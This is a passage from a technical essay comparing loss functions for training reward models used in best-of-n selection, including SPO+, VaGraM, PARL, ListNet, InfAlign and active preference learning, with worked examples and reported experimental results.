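If the model class contains the function that gives every output its mean reward, and the data are unlimited, minimising squared error recovers the means. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that any minimiser of the SPO loss also picks an output with the highest mean, so both losses lead to the same choice unless outputs tie for the highest mean. For example, if each of the four lengths could have its own score, least squares would give them scores of 3, 0, 4 and 2, and the SPO and SPO+ losses would both be zero.

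SPO+ needs further assumptions when rewards are noisy. Elmachtoub and Grigas's consistency theorem requires that the rewards for a given prompt have a continuous distribution with positive density everywhere, that this distribution be symmetric about its mean, and that only one decision be best at the mean. Gaussian noise meets the first two conditions. Ratings from 0 to 4 violate the first, and the two zeros for output B in the burn example also violate the second by making its ratings asymmetric.

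Asymmetry can reverse the choice, as in the made-up Pell Grant figures, where the mention costs 80% of students one point and gains the other 20% ten. Let d be the score for the mention minus the score for leaving it out. If a developer computes SPO+ from individual students' rewards, the average loss is

0.8 · max(0, 1 + 2d) + 0.2 · max(0, 10 − 2d),

which is lowest at d = −0.5. SPO+ therefore favours leaving the mention out, as the Bradley-Terry loss did, although the mean favours including it. The SPO loss and the softmax value don't have this problem, because the part that depends on the choice is linear in the rewards. Averaging over students before computing SPO+ would also fix it, but that takes several ratings of the same outputs.

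Outside these ideal conditions, the choice of loss can change which candidate wins when the model is misspecified (as with the straight lines), when data are scarce, or when the candidates change between training and use. With scarce data, each loss responds differently to noise, and there is no general rule about which responds better.

Decision-focused fits are especially vulnerable to such changes. Suppose the language model starts producing only answers of length 1 and 2, with rewards of 0 and 4. Scoring with the slope of −0.1, which had the lowest regret on the original four answers, now picks the answer with reward 0, while scoring with the least-squares slope picks the one with reward 4. Similarly, the curved scorer's scores of 0, 5, 7 and 6 pick the best of the four answers, but if the answer of length 2 is missing, they pick one with a reward of 2 when 3 is available. Regret on a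 fixed set depends only on which output wins, so minimizing it doesn't teach the model to rank the others. Best-of-n draws new candidates every time, so a developer would need to train on many different draws.

### Whether large reward models are misspecified

A reward model that is linear in output length is misspecified by design. One built on a large language model reads the whole prompt and output and has billions of adjustable weights, so it can probably represent a function close to the mean reward. If it fits the mean reward of every training output exactly, its squared error, SPO+ loss and regret on those outputs are all zero. The choice of loss could then affect only the model's scores on new prompts.

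There are some reasons for doubt. Training may stop well before it finds the best function the network could represent, and developers may prefer a small reward model because best-of-n must score every candidate. A larger network also doesn't fix the Bradley-Terry loss's problem with hidden context, but fitting ratings by squared error would, without a decision-focused loss.

Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, trained linear models and two-layer networks with 256 hidden units to predict the returns of 50 simulated assets. A limit on concentration forced the portfolio to spread its money. It also made the best portfolio change smoothly with the predictions, so Liu and Grigas could train on the SPO loss directly. With linear models, all the losses did about equally well when returns were nearly linear in the features, and SPO and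 SPO+ did best when returns were more strongly curved. The neural networks showed a similar pattern, with SPO beating SPO+. This is some evidence that flexible models can still benefit from decision-focused losses, but a small network on synthetic data is very different from a reward model that reads text.

For large reward models, scarce data and changing candidate outputs seem more likely to matter than a model class that can't represent the true reward. That weakens the case for decision-focused losses, since their clearest gains, in both theory and experiments, occur when the model class has this limitation.

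### Experiments with controlled misspecification

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on a shortest-path problem with 40 roads on a 5 × 5 grid. They generated travel costs from five features using polynomials of degree 1 to 8, but fitted only linear models with SPO+, squared error and absolute error, so the degree controlled how misspecified the models were. They used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training examples and ran 50 simulations per setting, with 10,000 test cases each.

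At degrees 1 and 2, the three losses performed about equally well, with squared error slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. The researchers suggest that SPO+ may overfit small, noisy datasets. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. They also tried random forests, which average many decision trees and can learn curved relationships. With 1,000 examples and degree 6 or 8, the forests beat least squares but did much worse than SPO+. With 5,000 examples, they roughly matched it. Changing the loss therefore achieved about as much as using more data and a more flexible model, which developers of reward models can usually do.

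Their portfolio test used 50 assets and a cap on portfolio variance, with polynomials of degree 1, 4, 8 or 16. The results were similar, but SPO+ needed higher degrees to outperform the alternatives. The test doesn't involve a distributional criterion, because the cap is a fixed constraint on risk and the objective is still the mean return.

In both experiments the set of roads or assets stayed the same from case to case, so the results don't show how well SPO+ would perform in best-of-n, where the candidates are new for every prompt.

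### What the risk bounds guarantee

The consistency theorem assumes unlimited data. Liu and Grigas bound the regret after training on a finite dataset. They assume that the class contains the true mean function and that the noise is symmetric and spread widely enough. When the possible decisions form a shape with flat sides, as in best-of-n, they prove that the excess regret of SPO+ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is now the number of training examples. They cite a rate of n^(−1/2) for squared error, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with SPO+ and four times as much with squared error.

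These are upper bounds, and Liu and Grigas leave open whether SPO+ can match the faster rate. They prove a rate of n^(−1/2) for SPO+ when the set of decisions has a smoothly curved boundary, as when choosing a portfolio with a limit on concentration. They also tested a version of SPO+ that rounds off the corners of the decision set on a task of choosing one of ten classes.

The constant in the bound for flat-sided decision sets gets worse quickly as the number of candidates grows. It contains a factor of at most 4.47^(1−m), where m is the dimension of the decision set. A choice among 16 candidates has 15 dimensions, so the factor is below one billionth. The bound shows that SPO+ eventually works under these assumptions, but a developer can't use it to decide how much data to collect. When the model class contains the true function, squared error currently has a stronger theoretical guarantee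 than SPO+.

### Flat gradients and unstable scales

To make training on the choice more reliable, later work often adds a small quadratic penalty to the decision problem, so that its solution changes smoothly with the predictions, and then trains on regret. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) argue in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* that the gradient is still zero over large regions.

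Best-of-n shows why. Suppose the system spreads its choice over the candidates with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, chosen to maximise Σ sᵢwᵢ − μ Σ wᵢ². If the top score leads the next by more than 2μ, the top candidate gets all the weight, and small changes in the scores have no effect. For the four answers, the lead equals the size of the slope. At the least-squares slope of 0.1 with μ = 0.04, the lead exceeds 2μ = 0.08, so the gradient is exactly zero. A softmax gradient also shrinks as the lead grows, but it never reaches zero.

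The 2025 paper therefore recommends minimising a surrogate even when the smoothed regret has a derivative. Besides SPO+, it considers a contrastive loss, which for best-of-n is

(sₖ − s★) + (r★ − rₖ),

or the regret plus the amount by which the returned output outscores the best one. For the four answers, this loss is 1.2 at slope −0.1 and 2.1 at slope 0.1, so it correctly prefers the negative slope. But its gradient doesn't register the jump in regret. It pulls the slope towards zero from both sides, where all the scores tie. In experiments on three types of optimisation problem, the 2025 paper reports that combining surrogates with a fast approximate solver gave regret comparable to the best existing methods, often in a third of the training time. That speed matters less for best-of-n, where finding the highest of n scores is trivial.

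Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, identify a further problem, which affects the many methods that perturb the predictions and observe how the decision changes. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant doesn't change the decision, so their scale can drift during training while the size of the perturbation stays fixed. If the predictions grow too large, the perturbation no longer changes the decision and learning stalls. If they become too small, the perturbation alone determines the decision, and some methods then imitate known solutions without improving the intended measure. Spitzer and Sanson propose regularising the predicted costs, which they found made training more reliable on several benchmarks.

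They count SPO+ among the methods that need this control. Its gradient raises the score of the best candidate and lowers the score of the candidate with the highest 2sᵢ − rᵢ. When the scores are very small, the latter is always the candidate with the lowest reward, regardless of which candidate the system would return. At the least-squares slope, for instance, SPO+ compares the best answer with the answer of length 1, although the system would return the answer of length 3.

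### Preferences and partial ratings

Computing regret requires the true rewards of the returned output and the best alternative, but most preference data show only which of two outputs a person preferred. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length, and the same scoring rule applies to two prompts. On the first, the short answer is better by 1 point. On the second, people prefer the long answer. If the long answer is better by 0.5 points, favoring short answers gives lower total regret, but if it is better by 3 points, favoring long answers does. People would vote for the long answer in either case, so their votes alone can't show which rule has lower regret.

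If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, a developer could estimate the difference in reward between two outputs from many votes on the pair. If 73% of the votes went to one output, for instance, its reward would be one point higher. The developer could use these estimates in SPO+, but any error in the preference model would distort them. In the Pell Grant example, only 20% of students would vote for the mention, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a difference of −1.39, although the true mean difference is +1.2. Decision-focused training on mean reward therefore needs ratings, a gold model's scores or some other measure of how large the differences are.

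Even ratings may cover only the output that a user saw. In *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026), Benslimane, Ye and colleagues study systems that learn while in use and observe only the total cost of each decision they make. SPO+ needs the costs of all the options, so the researchers combine two estimates of the gradient.

One estimate multiplies the observed cost by the gradient of the log-probability of the random prediction that led to the decision. For a softmax over outputs, the corresponding estimate multiplies the rating of one sampled output by the gradient of that output's log-probability. The average of this estimate is the gradient of V given earlier. It needs only that rating, provided the policy being trained drew the output, but it is noisy. The other estimate fits an auxiliary model to the observed costs by least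 squares and uses the model's predictions to fill in the missing costs. The system can then use SPO+ or another surrogate loss. This estimate is less noisy, but the auxiliary model's errors carry over to it.

If the auxiliary class contains the truth and the system keeps trying sufficiently varied decisions, the theory guarantees that the average squared gradient after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A small gradient doesn't imply a good policy, since the gradient is also zero at the softmax slope of 0.83 in the four-answer example. The guarantee also requires smoother surrogates than SPO+, so the support for SPO+ here is experimental.

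The closest of the four benchmarks to best-of-n has the system pick two of 15 items in each of 2,000 rounds. The table gives the mean cumulative regret, in thousands, over 30 runs, with standard errors. OFUL and linear Thompson sampling are standard methods that fit a linear cost model by regularised least squares and deliberately explore uncertain options.

| Method | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|
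| Both gradient estimates | 168 ± 15 |
| OFUL | 170 ± 15 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 179 ± 19 |
| Auxiliary-model estimate only | 199 ± 24 |
| Log-probability estimate only | 400 ± 45 |
| Greedy choice from predicted costs | 694 ± 34 |

The combined method clearly beat the greedy one, but its lead over OFUL was far smaller than the standard errors. On the shortest-path benchmark, OFUL had a lower mean regret than the combined method, 1.42 million compared with 1.50 million. On energy scheduling with real electricity prices, the combined method averaged 38.5 million and linear Thompson sampling 55.0 million. The auxiliary-model estimate alone did slightly better than both, at 35.0 million. Good exploration with a prediction-focused loss was therefore competitive on two benchmarks and clearly worse on one.

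Better feedback reduced regret more than most changes of method did. When the feedback included the cost of each selected item, the combined method's regret on the 15-item task fell from 168,000 to 71,000.

The auxiliary model was a neural network trained on squared error, while the model that made the decisions in these comparisons was linear. This would suit a developer who wants a small, fast reward model for best-of-n but can run a larger one during training. The larger model would estimate the missing rewards, and the decision-focused loss would determine which errors the smaller one makes. If the developer had enough compute to score every candidate with the larger model, they could use its scores directly.

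## Decision-focused losses proposed for learned proxies

SPO+ and the softmax policy value replace regret with objectives that gradient descent can optimise. Other proposals change which prediction errors count most, which outputs the reward model learns from, or how its scores are processed after fitting. Many of these proposals come from robot control or search ranking, where the learned proxy may be a model of physics, so the evidence for them doesn't always apply to language.

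### Weighting errors by their consequences

A robot needs fewer real trials if it can train its policy partly on experience predicted by a model of its environment. The model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its usual loss measures the distance between the predicted and observed states and treats every part of the state alike.

Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares the values of the two states instead. The value V of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from there on. For an observed next state z and a single prediction ẑ, the loss is

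(V(z) − V(ẑ))²,

averaged over the logged steps. Suppose a state consists of a position, a speed and the brightness of the background, and V = 4 × position + 2 × speed. A prediction that is wrong by 5 on brightness has a squared error of 25 but a value-aware loss of 0. A prediction that is wrong by 1 on position has a squared error of 1 and a value-aware loss of 16.

The method needs V, which is unknown during learning. The original version minimizes the loss for the worst V in a chosen class, which is practical for linear functions but difficult for neural networks. The iterative version uses the current estimate of V and updates the model as the estimate changes.

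*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) explains why the iterative version still tends to fail with neural networks. In the example, a prediction that is 1 too high on position and 2 too low on speed has zero loss, because the two errors cancel in V. A prediction that is 10 too high on position and 20 too low on speed also has zero loss, but its loss jumps to 400 if the next estimate of V is 4 × position + 3 × speed. The estimate of V is also unreliable far from the states the system has visited, so a low loss there may not indicate a good prediction.

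Their own loss, VaGraM, multiplies the squared error on each part of the state by the squared slope of V at the observed state:

VaGraM loss = Σⱼ (∂V/∂zⱼ)² (ẑⱼ − zⱼ)².

The two predictions now have losses of 32 and 3,200, since errors can no longer cancel. Brightness still has no weight.

On a simulated pendulum, the value-aware loss worked best when the model was linear. With a small neural network, it diverged soon after V changed, while VaGraM and squared error reached about the same solution. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, VaGraM and the standard loss did equally well with large networks. With networks cut from four layers of 200 units to two layers of 64, the standard loss could no longer keep the robot upright, but VaGraM kept almost all of its performance. VaGraM also did better with 15 irrelevant dimensions added to the state, though neither method was reliable with 20.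 As in the shortest-path experiments with SPO+, the gains appeared when the model was too limited for its task.

For a one-step choice among outputs, value-aware learning adds nothing to squared error. A reward model predicts a single number, the output's value, so the value-aware loss is just (r − s)². Voelcker and colleagues fitted the reward function itself by ordinary regression in all their experiments. The loss is also less decision-focused than its name suggests, because it measures the accuracy of values without accounting for which action is selected.

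Policy-aware model learning, a 2020 proposal by Abachi and colleagues, gets closer to the policy. It tries to match the policy gradient under the learned model (the direction in which training would move the policy) to the gradient under the true environment. The same idea can be written down for a reward model. If a softmax policy gives output i the probability πᵢ, and the score's error on that output is eᵢ = sᵢ − rᵢ, the error in the gradient for that output is

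πᵢ(eᵢ − ē), where ē is the average error under the policy.

Adding a constant to all scores therefore adds no loss, and neither do errors on outputs the policy never produces. But an accurate gradient doesn't guarantee that the model will choose a good output. With the three burn answers equally likely, the reward model that halves every score has a total squared gradient error of 0.023 and returns B, while the one that scores them 3.1, 3.0 and 2.0 has a smaller error of 0.005 but returns A. Voelcker and colleagues add that policy-aware learning and its relatives have scaling problems similar to those of value-aware learning, with no strong results outside toy settings.

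### Accuracy in chosen score ranges

Best-of-n usually returns an output with a high score, so a developer might care more about accuracy among good outputs than among bad ones. Shamir and Warmuth (2025), in *Selective Matching Losses*, show how to build a loss with this property. The developer chooses an increasing function h, called the link, that is steep where accuracy matters. For a rating r and a score s, the loss is

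L(s, r) = ∫ᵣˢ [h(z) − h(r)] dz.

If h(z) = z, the loss is half the squared error. If h(z) = e^z, the loss penalizes errors on high ratings much more. Scoring a 4 as 3 gives a loss of 20.1, while scoring a 1 as 0 gives a loss of 1. Scoring a 1 as 4 gives a loss of 43.7, which is useful because a bad output with a high score can be chosen.

Weighting each squared error by the importance of the rating would miss this last case. With weights of e^r, half the weighted squared error is 27.3 for scoring a 4 as 3 but 12.2 for scoring a 1 as 4, so the more dangerous mistake gets the smaller loss.

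The weakness appears when people disagree, because the best score for an output, as Shamir and Warmuth prove, is h⁻¹(E[h(rating)]), which is generally not the mean rating. The table applies their result to the ratings of the burn answers, using one link that stresses high scores and another that stresses low scores.

| Output | Mean rating | Best score, h(z) = e^z | Best score, h(z) = −e^(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
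| A | 3.0 | 3.10 | 2.90 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.78 | 1.54 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the second link, B falls from first place to last. A developer who only meant to make low scores more accurate would have unknowingly switched to a risk-averse criterion. Averaging each output's ratings before applying the loss would avoid this, because each output would then have a single fixed target, and the loss is lowest when the score equals that target.

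Shamir and Warmuth demonstrate the losses on a small problem with two features. One feature determines the high labels and the other determines the low ones, and a linear model can't fit both. With a link that is steep at high scores, the model fits the high labels well and the low ones poorly. Shamir and Warmuth name language-model alignment as an application, but this demonstration doesn't involve language.

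### Judging the reward by the policy trained on it

A bilevel method fits a reward model by solving two nested problems. The inner problem trains a policy to score well on the current reward model, and the outer problem adjusts the reward model based on an evaluation of the resulting policy. In principle this is the most direct way to account for reinforcement learning, but the result depends on how the policy is evaluated.

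Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, start from a gap in ordinary training from human feedback. Developers collect comparisons of a policy's outputs, fit a reward model to them, retrain the policy and repeat. Each fit treats the comparisons as fixed data, although changing the reward model would change the policy and therefore the outputs that people compare. PARL includes this dependence. For a reward model s_ν with adjustable weights ν, and π_ν as the policy that maximises its scores, the outer problem for human feedback is

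maximise over ν: E[ log-likelihood of the observed preference between y and y′ ], with y and y′ drawn from π_ν.

The likelihood is the Bradley-Terry one, so the outer objective still measures prediction, only on the policy's own outputs. PARL's general form also allows other measures of the policy. A version that targets policy value would be

maximise over ν: E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_ν.

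The two objectives can disagree. Suppose a language model gives good and poor answers equally often. People prefer a good answer to a poor one 95% of the time and choose at random between two answers of the same kind. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences exactly if good answers score 2.94 points higher than poor ones. Training then maximises the score minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a penalty weight of 1. PARL's inner problem doesn't have this penalty.

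| Score lead of good answers | Good answers after training | Preference loss on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 76% | 0.56 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 0.65 |

The less accurate reward model has the lower preference loss, even though it produces the worse policy. When 95% of answers are good, most comparisons are between two good answers, whose outcomes can't be predicted better than chance. The outer objective therefore rewards keeping some poor answers, because they make preferences easier to predict. Ordinary fitting on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't create this incentive, and neither does an outer objective based on policy value.

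Chakraborty and colleagues obtained better policies in experiments with simulated robots that walk, open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers compared the robots' behaviour according to a known true reward, with some deliberate mistakes. The researchers measured performance by true reward, averaged the results over five runs, and report needing up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. These results support accounting for the policy's effect on the data, at least in robot control, but the experiments didn't compare the two outer objectives.

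The main practical obstacle is computing the gradient used to adjust ν, which depends on how the fully trained policy would respond to a small change in the reward model. PARL's formula for this response contains the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective, which has one row and one column per policy weight. For a language model with a billion weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. The convergence proof assumes exact derivatives and a unique best policy for each reward model. Under these and other conditions, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, but as with the partial-feedback method, this doesn't guarantee a good policy.

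Penalty-based methods avoid the inverse. They adjust the reward model and the policy together and subtract a penalty for any shortfall of the policy on the inner problem:

outer objective − λ [ best achievable inner objective − the policy's inner objective ].

This method needs only first derivatives, but the developer has to estimate the best achievable inner objective, which takes another round of policy training. If λ is too small, the policy may not be one that the reward model would produce, but a very large λ makes the problem harder to optimise. The method works with either outer objective, so avoiding the Hessian doesn't by itself make training decision-focused.

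A simpler method is available for a single choice of output. With the usual penalty, weighted by β, the best policy has a closed form in which each output's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(s/β) and rescaled. The gradient of its policy value is then the one given earlier for the softmax policy value, with β as the temperature, so the two approaches coincide for this idealised policy. In practice, training stops short of the best policy, and the formula does not account for the difference.

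Using policy value as the outer objective also requires true rewards for the policy's own outputs. A developer who has these rewards could train the policy on them directly. Fitting a reward model is still worthwhile if the model will be used many more times, for instance to score new outputs that nobody has rated.

Some methods for training environment models already use policy performance as their outer objective. Voelcker and colleagues describe one, by Nikishin and colleagues, that differentiates through the policy's training to improve the policy's performance in the real environment. They include it among the methods with no strong results outside toy settings.

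### Stressing the top of the list

Best-of-n returns only the top output, so mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. Search engines have a similar problem, and researchers in that field developed losses that score a whole list at once. ListNet, from 2007, turns the true rewards and the scores into two sets of softmax probabilities, which describe how likely each item is to come first:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

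An output with a high reward has a large pᵢ, so a low score for it adds a lot to the loss. The loss needs a reward for every output in the list. If people only pick the best output, p is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest, and the loss becomes −log q for the winner. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Ziegler and colleagues used this loss in their GPT-2 study to fit a reward model to people's choices among four continuations, so language reward models have used a listwise loss since at least 2019.

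For the four answers of different lengths, with rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 2, the ListNet loss is lowest at a slope of about 0.075. The model then returns the longest answer, which has a reward of 2, just as it does with least squares. Putting all the target probability on the best answer raises the slope to about 0.42 but doesn't change which answer is returned. The best answer is longer than average, so the loss is lowest at a positive slope, and any positive slope makes the model return the longest answer. The loss puts weight on the best answer but doesn't measure the reward of the answer returned.

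Disagreement among raters causes a further problem, because softmax probabilities aren't linear in the rewards. In the made-up Pell Grant figures, applying ListNet to each student's rewards gives an average target probability of 0.42 for mentioning the grant. The resulting score for mentioning it is 0.34 lower than for leaving it out, although its mean reward is higher. Averaging the rewards first would fix this, as it does for SPO+.

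Researchers in machine translation have used versions that give extra weight to errors near the top of the list. These versions still measure only the ranking, so misordering two almost equal translations can be penalized as much as a mistake that loses a lot of quality.

Shamir and Warmuth object that the ordinary softmax separates a winner from the rest well but distinguishes poorly between two high scores. They replace exp(s) with exp(Q(s)), where Q gets steeper in the range that matters. The gradient for each item is its probability multiplied by the slope of Q, minus the same product for the true scores. This lets the loss depend on both an item's rank and its score. It may help when several outputs are good, but it needs calibrated true scores, because adding a constant to all of them now changes the loss.

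### Transforming scores for later use

A developer can also keep the fitted reward model as it is and change how training uses its scores. InfAlign, a 2024 method from researchers at Google, does this for language models whose outputs will later go through a procedure such as best-of-n. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to produce good outputs on average, but best-of-n returns only the best of several outputs, so occasional excellent outputs matter more than a good average.

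The method has two steps. Calibration replaces each score with its rank among the starting model's outputs for the same prompt:

u(x, y) = P( s(x, y′) ≤ s(x, y) ), with y′ drawn from the starting model.

An output that scores higher than 90% of the starting model's outputs gets u = 0.9, whatever the original scale. Training then maximises the mean of a transformed value, Φ(u), minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

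A short calculation shows what shape Φ should have for best-of-n. Suppose the aim is for the best of n outputs from the trained policy to beat the best of n from the starting model. Let G(u) be the share of the trained policy's outputs with a calibrated score of at most u. For continuous scores, the win rate is

W = 1 − ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) G(u)ⁿ du,

because the starting model's best output has density n u^(n−1), and the trained policy's best output is at or below u with probability G(u)ⁿ. Before training, G(u) = u. Shifting a little probability to outputs at some level v raises G(u) for every u ≥ v. Differentiating W shows that the benefit of this shift is, up to a constant, proportional to v^(2n−1).

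With n = 1, Φ is therefore just u. Raising an output from the 50th to the 90th percentile adds 0.40 to Φ, and raising it from the 90th to the 99th adds 0.09. With n = 4, Φ is u⁷, and the same improvements add 0.47 and 0.45. The exact curve applies only near the starting model, because for larger changes the best transformation depends on the trained policy. InfAlign uses exponential curves, which have a similar shape, and reported higher best-of-n win rates than standard training in tests on language models.

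An increasing transformation doesn't change which of n given outputs has the highest score, so it can't correct a reward model that wrongly ranks A above B. It has an effect only through reinforcement learning, which changes the outputs available to choose from. The steep curve puts more weight on the highest scores, where a reward model's errors may do the most harm. Calibration also needs enough samples from the starting model. With 100 samples per prompt, a developer can't reliably distinguish outputs above the 99th percentile, but for n = 16 that top 1% accounts for 27% of the range of u³¹.

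InfAlign's win rate also does not measure how large the improvements are. If a steep transformation makes the policy produce slightly better top answers but also many poor ones, the best-of-n win rate can rise while a single draw gets worse. A developer would therefore have to know in advance how the model will be used.

### Scores learned from best-of-n data

A similar transformation can enter the reward model unintentionally through its training data. Many developers create preference pairs by drawing N outputs, having a person or another model pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such pairs.

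They begin with a version in which the rejected output is a separate draw from the language model. If the person always identifies the truly best output and there are no ties, then with unlimited data the fitted score is

s(x, y) = log [ P(y is the best of N) / P(y in a single draw) ] + a constant for each prompt.

If a single draw has probability F of a reward no higher than y's and probability F⁻ of a strictly lower one, then y is the best of N with probability Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ. The fitted score therefore increases with the true reward, so the two rankings agree.

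The gaps between scores are only weakly related to the gaps between rewards. The table assumes that the language model produces each of the three burn answers a third of the time and that the person judges by the mean ratings.

| | True reward | Fitted with N = 2 | Fitted with N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's lead over A | 0.2 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| A's lead over C | 1.0 | 1.10 | 2.71 |
| Share of comparisons between A and C | – | 22% | 10% |

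The fitted leads would be the same if B's mean rating were 3.9 instead of 3.2. This is harmless for plain best-of-n, which needs only the ranking. But anyone who used these scores to measure regret or to weigh quality against speed would get results that depend on N.

In practice, developers take the rejected output from the same N candidates, either at random or by choosing the worst. The better output in each pair is then always the preferred one, so widening the gaps between scores can always lower the Bradley-Terry loss, and the loss has no minimum unless the scores are limited. If the model class is convex and bounded, the fitted scores approach those of the simpler version as N increases.

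The table also shows the trade-off that Pukdee and colleagues study. A larger N widens the gaps, which makes the correct order easier to learn from few examples. But it also concentrates the comparisons on the best output, so the data contain less information about the rest. In a synthetic test, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8 with 131,072 pairs, while a larger N did better with few pairs.

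They then trained reward models on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, in place of the true reward. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, with a quarter of the preference labels but twice as many generated responses. As the number of pairs grew, smaller values of N matched the accuracy of larger ones but never exceeded it, as they had in the synthetic test.

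Further experiments changed which responses the language model contributed. According to the theory, the gap between two outputs grows faster with N when more candidates lie between them in quality. Adding weaker responses improved accuracy on a safety dataset, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, and adding more high-scoring responses reduced it. A developer could use this to tailor the data to a particular decision without changing the loss. However, all these results measure accuracy on pairs, and Pukdee and colleagues leave open how the data affect the policies trained afterwards.

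### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Another way to focus on what matters is to decide which pairs people should compare. Standard methods ask about the pairs whose score difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a wide margin of error is harmless if the sign of the difference is already clear. Their greedy method asks about the pair with the largest

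margin of error − |estimated score difference|.

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 0.5. The standard approach picks the first pair because its margin of error is wider. The greedy method picks the second, whose value is 0.3 compared with −1 for the first, because only the second pair's winner is still in doubt.

The greedy method can need far fewer labels than the standard approach. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. The standard approach needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and the greedy method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 versus 200 labels when d = 100 and ε = 0.1. A more elaborate version of the method has a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the problem's difficulty. Both versions assume that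 a linear model of the features describes people's preferences exactly and that no pair is a perfect tie. Zhao and Jun report that their methods improved on existing ones in tests of reward-model accuracy and best-of-n.

The aim is to get the sign of the reward difference right for every pair, which is different from maximising policy value. The number of labels needed to decide between two outputs is roughly proportional to one over the squared difference in their rewards. Halving the difference quadruples the labels needed but halves the reward lost by choosing wrongly. A method designed to reduce regret would at some point stop collecting labels for A and B, which differ by only 0.2, and move on to pairs where a wrong choice loses more reward.

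Zhao and Jun reject regret as the measure partly because it ignores the order of the losing outputs. The objection is reasonable if regret is measured on one fixed set of candidates. But best-of-n draws new candidates each time, so an output that loses in one set may be the best in another. Measuring regret over many random sets would account for the order and still give less weight to near ties.

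### Regret as a model of what people prefer

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) use "regret" differently in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, to describe how people judge unfinished reasoning. Someone comparing two partial solutions to a maths problem will probably think about where each is heading and what a better next step would have been. A model that only adds up the rewards earned so far would not capture this, since neither partial solution has reached an answer.

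For a step o that follows a partial solution q, they define

regret = V*(q) − Q^μ(q, o).

Here V* is the value of continuing from q in the best way, and Q^μ is the value of taking step o and then continuing with μ, the policy that produced the text. The probability that a person prefers one partial solution to another is a logistic function of the difference in regret, and people are more likely to prefer the one with less regret. The method, RePO, uses this formula to train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It is related to direct preference optimisation, which uses the log-ratio between the trained and starting models' probabilities as the score. RePO adds a correction for how far μ differs from the best policy.

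The correction disappears when choosing among complete outputs, each treated as a single step. Both outputs follow the same prompt, so V* cancels, and no later steps remain, so Q^μ is the output's reward. This leaves the Bradley-Terry model. RePO could therefore matter for scoring intermediate steps, but it gives no new rule for best-of-n over finished answers. It also needs information about the policy that generated the text, which old preference datasets may not include. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data, but these are gains in the trained language models and provide little evidence about how to fit a reward model.

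### Tests on language reward models

Most evidence from reward models that score language concerns data and listwise losses: the best-of-n pairs, the active choice of comparisons, and the best-of-four choices used for the GPT-2 model. InfAlign and RePO also have results for language, but InfAlign takes the reward model as given and RePO doesn't use one. The results for VaGraM and PARL come from simulated control.

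None of these proposals trains a language reward model directly on the true reward of the outputs it selects. Training on the softmax policy value would be a simple way to do this. A developer could score many candidate outputs per prompt with a gold model, train one small reward model on squared error and another on the softmax value, and compare the gold rewards of the outputs each one selects on new prompts. Using the same candidates, gold scores and starting weights for both models would isolate the effect of the loss.

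## The case for ranking outputs by the spread of their rewards

If training perfectly minimised a loss built on policy value, the system would return the output with the highest mean reward. Supporters of distributional criteria object to that target because two outputs with similar means can differ greatly in how badly they serve some people.

In a new pair of outputs, everyone gives output A a rating of 6, while 80% of people give output B a 10 and the other 20% give it −5.

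| Criterion | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 | B |
| Median | 6 | 10 | B |
| Pairwise votes | 20% | 80% | B |
| 10th percentile | 6 | −5 | A |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 6 | −5 | A |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 6 | 4 | A |

Even mild caution changes the winner from B to A. B's ratings have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 6, so the mean minus λ standard deviations is 7 − 6λ, and A wins once λ exceeds 1/6. The mean of the worst cases (CVaR) also favours A whenever those cases make up less than 75% of the total.

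How bad B is depends partly on whether the same 20% of users dislike it each time. Suppose a system answers 100 prompts of this kind, always with a B-type output. If a different random fifth of users dislikes each answer, about 94% of users average above 6, so nearly everyone gains compared with A-type answers. If it is the same fifth every time, those users average −5. The overall mean is 7 in both cases. A quantile computed separately for each prompt is also the same in both, so it is a crude way to protect a group that the system fails repeatedly. If the system could recognise the users who dislike B, it could give them A and everyone else B, for a mean of 9.2.

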